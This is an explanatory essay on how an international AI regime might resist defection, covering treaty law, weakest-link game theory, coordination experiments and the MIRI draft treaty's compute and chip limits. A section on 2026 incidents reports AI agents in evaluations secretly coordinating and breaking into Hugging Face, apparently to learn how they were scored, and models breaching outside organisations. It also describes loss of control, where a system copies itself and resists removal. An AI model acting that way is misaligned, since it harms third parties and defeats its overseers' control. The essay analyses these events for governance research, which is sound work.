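# Designing an International AI Regime That One Defector Cannot Break: Compliance, Entry and Exit

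## What an AI regime closed to defection would have to do

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures through which states govern a matter together. States run such regimes for nuclear material, chemical weapons, fisheries and the ozone layer. Some regimes still work despite a fair amount of rule-breaking. A fishing agreement, for example, still protects some fish if one member overfishes. Advanced AI may need a stricter regime, in which one state that cheats, quits or never signs cannot undo everyone else's protection.

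Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman made that demand in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection AI, so he was calling for rules on his own business.

### Five principles and three regimes

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI governance has to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. Precaution means preventing harm rather than responding to it, since some harm could be irreversible, and whoever builds or owns a system must prove that it is safe. Agile rules change as the technology does. Inclusion mainly means that companies help write the agreements and sign them, though states keep a final veto. Targeted rules fit the tool to the risk, such as controls on chip sales for one danger and voluntary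 guidance for another.

Impermeability is the hardest of the principles to meet. Bremmer and Suleyman hold that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country, company or technology, because a single "breakout" model could do untold damage. Cuts in greenhouse gases, by contrast, add up, so every tonne one country avoids counts whatever its neighbours do. They therefore want AI governance to be "as impermeable as possible" across the whole globe and the whole supply chain, from chip making through data collection and training to the end user. Joining should be easy enough to draw everyone in, and leaving "costly enough to deter noncompliance". *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (December 2023), their restatement in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, drops the qualifier "as possible" and says that "just one defection" could let a dangerous model escape.

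They propose at least three overlapping regimes to put these principles into practice. The first is a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would inform governments about what AI can do and what risks it carries. The United Nations has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which comes close to this. The second would manage the rivalry between the United States and China and slow the spread of dangerous systems. An outside party would police the guardrails, and monitoring of chips and data centres would use arms-control methods. The last is a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which central bankers and finance ministries watch for systemic risk. It would respond to AI crises, with the power to take down an extremely dangerous uploaded model or direct national authorities to do so.

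The essay names some tools, but Bremmer and Suleyman never explain how any of them would make the regime watertight, entry easy or exit costly. A board with take-down powers gives states no reason to join, and monitoring data centres does not penalise those that leave. *Beyond the Paradox*, a friendly reply from One World Trust, which favours stronger global institutions, calls impermeability "absolutely essential" but makes much the same complaint, that it is not clear how a regime with no gaps would come about. It also notes the lack of an overarching convention to tie the three regimes together, and adds that enforcement is already weak in too many treaties. Its own suggestions go as far as exploring a world federal government, which gives an idea of how hard a watertight regime would be to achieve.

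### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was one when Bremmer and Suleyman wrote, but it has not been one for a long time.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform about 9 × 10^25 in 100 days. Bremmer and Suleyman reported in 2023 that the compute used for the most powerful models had grown about tenfold a year for ten years. Compute attracts regulators because training on that scale takes buildings, electricity and a great many specialised chips, all of which inspectors can find and count. It is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and probably getting worse, because improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply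 after the initial training, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A model's weights (or parameters) are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. No one can recall the copies, and misuse is harder to prevent and trace than with a model that stays on its developer's servers, a point that IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) highlights from the same safety report. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama-1 did within days of its debut in March 2023. Because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, a regime has the most control over it before and during training, and loses most of that control once the weights are released or leaked.

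### What a treaty can bind a state to

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets the rules for making and ending one. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties. Article 34 is an obstacle to a global regime because it says a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Members cannot use military force to get that consent, because Article 52 voids any treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force.

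States join a treaty in stages, and newspapers often report the first stage as if it were the last. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains that when a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not yet bind the state to it. A count of signatures can therefore overstate how many states a regime binds. Signing expresses a willingness to continue and obliges the state in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound by ratifying, and the gap between the two steps gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can reach the same legal position through accession, if the treaty allows it or all the parties agree.

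Withdrawal is a separate act with its own rules. A party may leave as the treaty's terms provide, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that there is no right to leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In those cases, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Its future obligations end when the withdrawal takes effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a designer can include obligations that continue after a state leaves.

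No world authority would enforce an AI regime. In *Against Consent*, the lawyer Guzman (2012) calls the lack of coercive enforcement the signature feature of international law. The UN Security Council is a rare and partial exception, since it can authorise states to use force but cannot order them to, and it has no enforcement arm of its own. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. A treaty limiting dangerous AI would surely be of that kind, so by default one party's serious breach would give every other party a legal right to stop complying too.

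### Four kinds of defection

Bremmer and Suleyman use "loopholes," "weak links" and "rogue defectors" more or less interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish four events: a member cheats while staying in, a member leaves, a state stays out from the start, or restricted chips and models leak from a member's territory, perhaps against its wishes. Only cheating is by definition a breach. A lawful exit breaks no rule, and the rules do not bind a state that never joined.

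Because cheating is secret, the regime must first be able to detect it, and early enough for a response to matter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that can prove or restrict how their owners use them, includes a small game-theoretic model of this problem. In that model, an agreement holds if others detect a defection fast enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at or below 75%, if the parties put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10% or more, and if they consider victory no more than about 1.5 times as good as the balance under the agreement. In a rough version of the calculation, life under the agreement is worth 1, a won race 1.5, and a lost race or a catastrophe 0. The expected value of defecting is then 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, roughly the same as complying. If late detection raises the chance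 of winning to 95%, the expected value rises to 1.28, which makes defecting better than complying.

The weakest assumption is the figure of 1.5. A government that thinks victory is three times as good as the agreement expects a payoff of about 2 from defecting, even with the quick detection. In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman described Washington and Beijing as each seeing AI as a zero-sum contest that would give the winner a decisive edge, which is roughly the belief under which the arrangement fails. Stricter hardware controls do not always help either. If chips only reveal a violation, the other side can drop its own restraint at once. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if chips block forbidden work, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the block gains time while its rival is still unlocking its own machines.

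To deal with a state that announces its departure, a regime needs exit terms that set the length of notice, what the leaver has to give up, and which duties outlast its membership. Better inspection does not help in this case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a leaver to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the remaining members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems afterwards. It would still be subject to "Protective Actions" after leaving if credible evidence showed it working towards superintelligence. Members would agree to these terms while still inside the regime, and the Vienna Convention allows such terms, but a departing state might not honour them. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United Nations'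 refusal to recognise the withdrawal as legitimate did not bring it back.

A state that stays out has no obligations under the regime for members to enforce. Members can still change its outside option, meaning what it gets if it does not belong, by reserving chips, models or markets for one another. They can also share enough of the benefits of AI to make joining attractive. The IAEA rests on a similar trade, in which states get peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to build weapons. A single capable holdout could also give every member a reason to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when a member might lawfully quit by pleading a fundamental change of circumstances, and thinks a likely case is an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

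Leaks can happen without a decision by any government. A thief can copy a model's weights, a trader can divert a shipment of chips, or a company can publish a model that it thought was harmless. Threatening the state concerned may make it more careful next time, but it won't recover weights that have already leaked. The regime therefore has to prevent leaks through physical and technical measures, such as securing weights and recording where chips go. The take-down power that Bremmer and Suleyman would give their stability board could remove a model from a public website, but not from a private disk.

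These remedies also conflict with each other. Bremmer and Suleyman want members to lose a lot by leaving, in order to "deter noncompliance", but that discourages them from leaving. Quiet cheating then looks more attractive to a government that regrets joining, especially if it would lose a lot by leaving openly. Finke likewise expects violations to become more likely if an agreement leaves members too little sovereignty, with the breaking point coming early if members cannot switch off one another's chips.

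### Why strict terms can empty a regime

Every measure that would tighten an AI regime would also burden its members, who would have to accept inspectors in their data centres, limits on what their companies may build, and duties that continue after they leave. Any state can refuse these terms. According to Guzman, supporters of a treaty usually win over reluctant states by weakening it, and the text that finally gets everyone's consent is ambiguous or empty. Bremmer and Suleyman ask for both universal membership and watertight rules, but treaty negotiators ordinarily trade one for the other.

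Most governments fear overregulating AI more than underregulating it, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. That fear grows with every capable state that stays outside the regime. Finke adds that a government's view of AI's risks and benefits probably changes faster than its view of most subjects, so it will want a plausible way to leave before it agrees to join.

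One way around the problem is to attach the unwelcome rules to something that states badly want. This has a mixed record, because it can persuade states to join without stopping them from cheating. Developing countries accepted the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property because they could not join the World Trade Organization without it. Guzman writes that most would have preferred to do without TRIPS, and that compliance has been a major issue since.

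Guzman argues that a good rule with patchy compliance is better than no rule. A ban on war crimes, for example, is worth having if it prevents some of them. The argument applies only partly to AI. Partial compliance would still reduce the number of places a dangerous model could come from, which is worth a lot. But if Bremmer and Suleyman are right that one escape is enough to do the damage, members would bear the burden of strict rules while remaining exposed to anyone who ignored them, and they would know this when deciding whether to sign.

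However, the level of strictness states will accept can change. Finke thinks that governments that strongly believe in the danger give less weight to their sovereignty, and points to the nuclear case, where states that feared a war they could not survive let international inspectors into their facilities. States negotiated the creation of the IAEA while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt. According to Just Security, there was no comparably visceral evidence about AI at the time of writing. Without such evidence, it said, governments might build the necessary institutions only after a first emergency, in time to avert the next one.

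## Work out which AI risks a single defector can release

Bremmer and Suleyman's case for a watertight regime depends on how the efforts of separate actors combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual contributions can determine the level of a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they contributed. The level may be the sum of the contributions, as with cuts in greenhouse gases. It may equal the largest contribution, which Hirshleifer called the best shot, as in research, where the strongest effort makes the breakthrough for everyone. Or it may equal the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest link.

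*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) describes his example of a weakest link, an imaginary island called Anarchia. The island has no government. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. Because the land is flat, the sea floods everybody if it gets over any one dike.

Citizens who build low dikes flood their own houses too, and any height above the lowest dike on the island is wasted, so everyone wants to match everyone else. When contributions are summed, each person would rather the others contributed, and when only the best shot counts, most people can wait for someone else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three versions in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, free riding was least common under the weakest link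 and most common under the best shot.

A pure weakest-link problem lacks the usual temptation to cheat. This makes it an odd description of AI, because a state that secretly trains a forbidden model may hope to gain a lead over everyone else. A single breach can harm the whole world and still seem advantageous to whoever commits it.

### What smallpox eradication had in its favour

According to Anomaly's (2009) review of *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett's book arranges global public goods along a spectrum, from those that one country can supply alone to those that need every country. Eradicating polio needs every country, but the world can slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little to matter.

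AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, reprinted a table from the book that has a further category called mutual restraint, for goods that countries supply by refraining from something. Barrett puts securing nuclear materials under weakest link and nuclear non-proliferation under mutual restraint. A state usually gains nothing from guarding its plutonium badly, so its neighbours can offer to pay for better locks. But a state that wants a bomb expects to gain from having it, and money for locks won't change its mind. Guarding model weights closely resembles securing nuclear materials, and refraining from training a forbidden model closely resembles non-proliferation.

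Smallpox eradication is the standard success story for a weakest-link good. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) traces the worldwide programme to 1958, when the World Health Assembly adopted a Soviet proposal by majority vote after intense negotiations. Governments had to coordinate because the disease would otherwise return from one country to another, which *Rethinking malaria*, a comparison of disease programmes, calls "ping-pong smallpox". The United States and the Soviet Union both strongly backed the campaign at the height of their rivalry. Independent experts certified the eradication in December 1979, according to *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* (Bhattacharya, 2008), which also warns that official rhetoric differed from practice and that field managers and local communities strongly influenced how and when the campaigns finished.

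The smallpox campaign had two advantages that an AI regime would lack. Governments did not expect smallpox in their own populations to give them an edge over their rivals. Lapses could also be repaired, because vaccinators could go back to a country if the virus returned. The programme took about two decades and could survive many local failures, whereas a regime that has to prevent the release of a dangerous model may not survive a single failure.

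### When the weakest link is only the weaker one

Few public goods depend on the smallest contribution alone. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) defines a softer "weaker-link" good, for which adding to the smallest contribution helps most but adding to larger ones still helps. In one example, two countries can each contribute up to two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If one country gives one unit and the other gives nothing, each gets a benefit of 2. A second unit from the first country would raise that benefit to 3, while a unit from the other country instead would raise it to 4.

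Free riding can return in this softer case. In another of Arce and Sandler's examples, the returns to extra contributions diminish more sharply. Both countries would be better off if each gave two units, for a net payoff of 4 each, but either could then get 4.5 by dropping to one unit. In the stable outcomes, one country gives one unit and gets a payoff of 1, while the other gives nothing and gets 3.

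Arce and Sandler class the enforcement of treaties against smuggling as a "weaker-link" good, which means the smallest effort has the most effect on the result. They class verification as a "better-shot" good, where the largest effort matters most. If that holds for AI, a few states with good intelligence services could do much of the monitoring for everyone, but the laxest customs service would weaken chip export controls the most.

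*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) models countries that can leave an agreement whenever they would benefit from leaving. In the model, identical countries need no agreement, since each already wants to match the rest. An agreement could help countries that differ, but it fails unless some members pay others. The country that wants the least protection sets the level for all, and it has no reason to do more than it wants unless it is compensated.

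With such transfers, differences between countries can help make even an agreement that includes everyone stable. The most favourable case is one in which a few countries would choose much more protection than the rest if left to themselves. But Caparrós and Finus also find that the differences that make agreements stable tend to go with small gains from cooperation, so universal membership is weak evidence that an agreement achieves much.

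### The arithmetic of many careful actors

A regime can fail just because it has many members, even if none of them is especially careless. Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The values of p below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

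| Capable actors | Yearly chance for each | At least one breach in a year | At least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 22% |

Even if each of twenty organisations has only a 1% yearly risk of a breach, at least one will more likely than not have a breach within five years. Reducing the number of capable actors from 20 to 5 lowers the overall risk as much as making each of the 20 four times safer. It may also be easier to achieve, or at least to check, because inspectors can count large data centres more readily than they can measure carefulness. However, the remaining five will hold a great deal of power, and the other fifteen will want something in return.

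The calculation changes if the actors differ. If 19 actors each have a 0.1% yearly risk of a breach and one has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 12%. Making the 19 perfectly safe would only lower it to 10%, while reducing the careless actor's risk to 0.1% would lower it to 2%. Bremmer and Suleyman's argument is strongest in cases like this, where one actor is much riskier than the rest.

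When the individual probabilities are small, however, the total is close to their sum. Removing one of 20 equally risky actors lowers the yearly risk from 18.2% to 17.4%, a modest gain. So even where a single breach would be a disaster, the chance of a breach adds up much as emissions do, and a regime with gaps still provides some safety, though less with each year that passes.

The table assumes that actors fail independently, which is doubtful. If all 20 actors used the same flawed security software, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one breach would be lower than the table shows. But each additional rival may also push the others to take more risks, which would raise p and make a breach more likely than the table shows.

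### Why trust fails in large groups

Even actors with nothing to gain from defecting may fail to protect one another. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this in 1990 with the minimum-effort game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Under their standard payoffs, a player earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and 70 cents if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 10 cents.

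Once a group has settled on 7, no one can profit by choosing a lower number. Yet in all seven of the original groups, which had 14 to 16 members, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Fixed pairs did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching the best outcome. The decline was also hard to reverse permanently. Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* reports that players moved quickly to high numbers when the experimenters removed the penalty for exceeding the minimum, but fell back once the penalty returned.

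Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several experiments of this kind. They show how sharply the outcome in the fifth round depends on the number of players:

| Players in the group | Groups tested | Groups whose lowest choice was 7 | Groups whose lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
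| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A short calculation makes the pattern less surprising. Suppose every other player will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 1 guarantees 70 cents, while picking 7 pays $1.30 if all the others pick 7 and 10 cents if any of them picks 1. So 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others pick it is at least one half. With one other player, that player needs only a 50% chance of picking 7, but in a group of 15, each of the other 14 needs a chance of about 95%, if they choose independently. A government deciding whether to hold back its AI companies faces a similar calculation, made harder because some other governments may actually profit from defecting.

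Devetag and Ortmann conclude from a wide survey of experiments that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Players coordinate better when the best outcome pays more, when effort costs less, and when they have more rounds to experiment. Weber started with pairs and added people until each group had 12. Several groups stayed above the minimum when newcomers had seen the group's history. No group did when newcomers had not seen it, or when the group began with 12 people. These results favour starting a treaty with the few states that matter most and letting later members see a record of compliance.

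Riedl and colleagues let players choose their partners, with both sides having to agree, and groups of 8 and even 24 settled on the highest number. Careful players shut out careless ones in the early rounds, and the careless ones soon became careful. Exclusion reduced the careless players' income and protected the players who had excluded them from their low numbers. An AI regime can reproduce only the first effect. Members can refuse to trade chips with a reckless state, but a model released there can still harm them.

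Another possible remedy is a conditional promise. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, prove that if each player can commit to match the others' minimum, players no longer need to trust each other, because nobody risks being the only one to make the effort. They have in mind contracts written in code that hold deposits and pay out automatically. A treaty that takes effect only after certain states have ratified it uses part of the same idea. But while code can check a deposit automatically, governments would have to find out what their rivals are doing in their data centres before they could match it.

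Governments can also negotiate for years, which the players could not. Talking only partly solves the problem, since Weber notes that large groups still find it difficult to coordinate when they can communicate. Experiments with students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how diplomats will behave, but they show that a shared interest in safety is not enough by itself to ensure coordination.

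### Which AI risks need only one actor

The release of a dangerous open-weight model is the clearest weakest-link risk in AI, since nobody can recall the copies. If nine developers hold back and a tenth publishes, their restraint has only delayed the harm. The harm depends on the most dangerous model that anyone has released, so a new model that is no more capable than those already public adds little. A rule binding every developer would therefore make sense only above some level of danger, and most open-weight models could be exempt.

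Weights can also be stolen from a single careless holder, such as a company or data centre in a state that fully intends to comply. Theft is less final than publication if the thief keeps the copy private, because few people can then misuse the model, but the thief could also publish it. As with nuclear materials, members worried about a company's weak security have good reason to help improve it.

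Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. How far the harm from one developer's failure could spread depends on what the system can do next. If it can only disrupt the company that runs it, other countries have little reason to worry. If it can copy itself to outside computers, obtain money and resist removal, a single failure could threaten everyone, and other developers' caution would offer little protection. The likelihood of this second case is disputed, and it affects the need for a watertight regime more than anything else on the list.

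AI Impacts classed the technical work on control as a single-best-effort problem, because one country could solve it for all. This is true of the research, but adoption is still a weakest-link problem because every developer would have to use the solution. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues also point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures may advance AI capabilities or require advanced capabilities to work, so a state that shares its safety methods may strengthen its rivals.

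Misuse risks differ in how far the harm from a single act can spread. The harm from fraud, propaganda and most hacking accumulates over many separate acts, so a country that halves the number of AI-assisted scams does some good whatever its neighbours do. But one group with one sufficiently capable model might be enough to start a pandemic with a biological weapon. The weakest link could be a model's developer, a thief or a supplier of biological materials, so AI rules are only one of the possible barriers.

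The harms from most accidents also add up. A faulty medical system harms the patients of the hospitals that use it, and national regulators can deal with it much as they deal with faulty drugs. The exceptions are accidents involving systems that can act across networks, and there have been several small examples in 2026.

### Accidents that left the laboratory in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the episode in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its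 models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Agents under test or in training also reached other outside systems that year, including a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

These incidents are good evidence that one developer's mistake can affect people unconnected to it, including people in another country. They also complicate Bremmer and Suleyman's view that the weakest link is the worst-governed actor, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's best-resourced developers and both had extensive safety programmes. If a "breach" means an agent getting from a test into someone else's computers, the 1% yearly risk used above looks far too low.

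They are much weaker evidence that one actor can release a global catastrophe. Breaking into a company or reaching a government portal is far less serious than causing harm that nobody can contain. OpenAI was also able to act against its agents once it had identified them, which no developer could do if the weights had been published. The incidents were not defection either, since no international regime prohibited the tests and the companies did not intend the intrusions. They help show how often containment fails, but provide little evidence of how bad the worst failure would be.

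### Reasons to doubt the weakest-link premise

The most practical objection is that very few actors can build a frontier model. Blomquist and colleagues note that the gap between the countries that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use it could leave cooperation on safety to "a few key decision-makers". They also suggest that powerful states might act as a "privileged group", meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. A country that fears its own models might make them safe for selfish reasons, and everyone else would benefit. Most governments could then stay outside a treaty on training without weakening it much, though they would still matter if they hosted chips or stolen weights. However, Blomquist and colleagues caution that great powers that decide separately may provoke one another into racing, which reduces the good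 they do.

Defences are another reason for doubt. Software companies can repair the flaws that a dangerous model might exploit, and health services can prepare for an outbreak. If these measures stopped nine in ten breaches from becoming catastrophes, 20 actors with a 1% yearly breach risk would produce a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe instead of 18%, and about 10% over five years. A regime that only delayed the spread of a dangerous model would then be worth having, because defenders could use the delay to prepare. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for pandemics, because preparing for a pandemic is slow and people die when the preparation fails.

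The mutual-restraint category may fit the hardest part of the problem better than the weakest-link category does. AI Impacts applied mutual restraint to a race between governments to build superintelligence, in which each would be tempted to capture the benefits for itself. If that is right, better security and help for careless members would deal with leaks and thefts, but deterring a determined defector would require consequences that outweigh its expected gain.

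Despite these objections, strict rules are still needed for the small class of models that one actor could use, lose or publish with catastrophic results. The number of actors may also grow. If training a model of a given capability becomes cheaper, the number could rise from five to 20, which would raise the yearly chance of a breach in the example from 5% to 18% even if each actor were as careful as before.

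## Choose what the rules limit and how much of the supply chain they cover

A treaty against dangerous models would ideally limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities until its developer has trained it, and by then the dangerous model exists. Treaty designers have therefore looked for other things to limit, most of which come earlier and are easier to count.

| What the treaty limits | How well outsiders can observe it | How a violator could get round it | Legitimate activity it burdens |
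|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Well at the few factories that make them, less well after sale | Hoard chips, smuggle them or build a separate supply chain | Ordinary AI services, which need the same chips |
| Data centres | Well if they are large | Spread the work over many small sites | Cloud computing, and military and intelligence computing |
| Training runs | Only with access to the site or its chips | Train more efficiently, or build on an existing model | Large models for science and industry |
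| Model capabilities | Only after training, and imperfectly | Add tools or computing time after the test | Little, if the tests are accurate |
| Release of weights | Immediately, because release is public | Leak the weights, or use the model privately | Independent research, and countries that cannot train their own models |
| Use | Poorly outside large commercial services | Run a private copy | Users' privacy |
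| Research | Poorly | Move abroad, or have AI systems do the research | Much of computer science |

Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would require a year's notice to leave, measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", named after one of Nvidia's AI chips. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published it in November 2025. They think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

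This favours limits on training over limits on use. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but that a few can then run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, concludes that a regime should prevent such models from being built, because containing them could mean monitoring even very small clusters.

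A ban on releasing dangerous weights would be simple to check, but the regime would learn of a violation too late to reverse it. The ban also wouldn't prevent theft or stop the developer from using the model internally. It makes more sense as a supplement to a training limit than as a substitute for one.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. They regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and they doubt that anyone will learn to control such a system before somebody builds one. Their draft, the most detailed proposal of its kind, is strict for these reasons.

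An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system day to day. The two countries would get this privilege because no agreement could work without them and a small council can change the rules quickly. Other powerful states might join the council later.

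The draft would bar developers from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. For runs above 10^22 FLOP but within these limits, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so the council would not have to prove intent.

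Many existing models were trained with more compute than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using these models. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold because they expected models below it to be harmless with the methods of the time, and to leave some margin for better methods. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

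Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore do some unapproved training, but it would be a very slow way to break the ban.

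A hundred such clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked together without losing speed, and their chips would cost about $50 million. The draft forbids linking small clusters to evade the rules and restricts research into training methods that would make such linking practical. The other restricted subjects are better ways to train general-purpose models, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

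Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway because AI improves through both more computation and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They think enforcement is feasible because few people can do the work, perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, of whom some hundreds may be critical. But they admit that a small group with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without attracting much attention.

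Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of the whole agreement. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise computing, although Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

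A government that doubts the risk of extinction is unlikely to accept this burden, but it might still want some of the monitoring. Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it. A less worried group of states could count chips and register large training runs now, ban only runs above a much higher threshold or none at all, and decide about stricter limits later. Restrictions on research would be harder to postpone, since nobody can withdraw an efficient method after publication.

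### Where the chip supply chain is narrow

New AI chips are easier to control than old ones because they pass through several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that a regime could monitor or close them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates the processors. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly, and two or three companies dominate the market for it.

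Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced processors in mid-2025. Most AI chips were made with one generation of its technology, which probably only two or three plants could use. These figures may have changed since, but the supply chain is unlikely to have become easy to copy. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

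China is the main exception. When Scher and colleagues wrote, it was building its own supply chain, which already produced some notable AI chips. Their examples of clusters that would need monitoring include CloudMatrix 384, a system from the Chinese company Huawei. As Chinese production grows, foreign suppliers lose the ability to cut China off, so a regime that relied only on foreign chokepoints would weaken every year. If China were a member, inspectors could monitor its factories like everyone else's.

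China might be hard to persuade to join on these terms, however. The draft would restrict research into better chipmaking, which would tend to keep the current leaders ahead. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even within one member state, would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States could block the machines that Chinese factories need to catch up. China could block American purchases in the same way, but this veto would be worth less to China because it is behind.

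Taiwan is a further complication because it makes most of the chips but its legal status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

A regime also has to decide how much of the supply chain its rules cover. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with memory production, processor fabrication and the later steps up to server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. They treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. Members could presume that chip sales to one another would be approved, but they could not presume this for equipment. The council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, so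 that no member could stockpile them and then leave.

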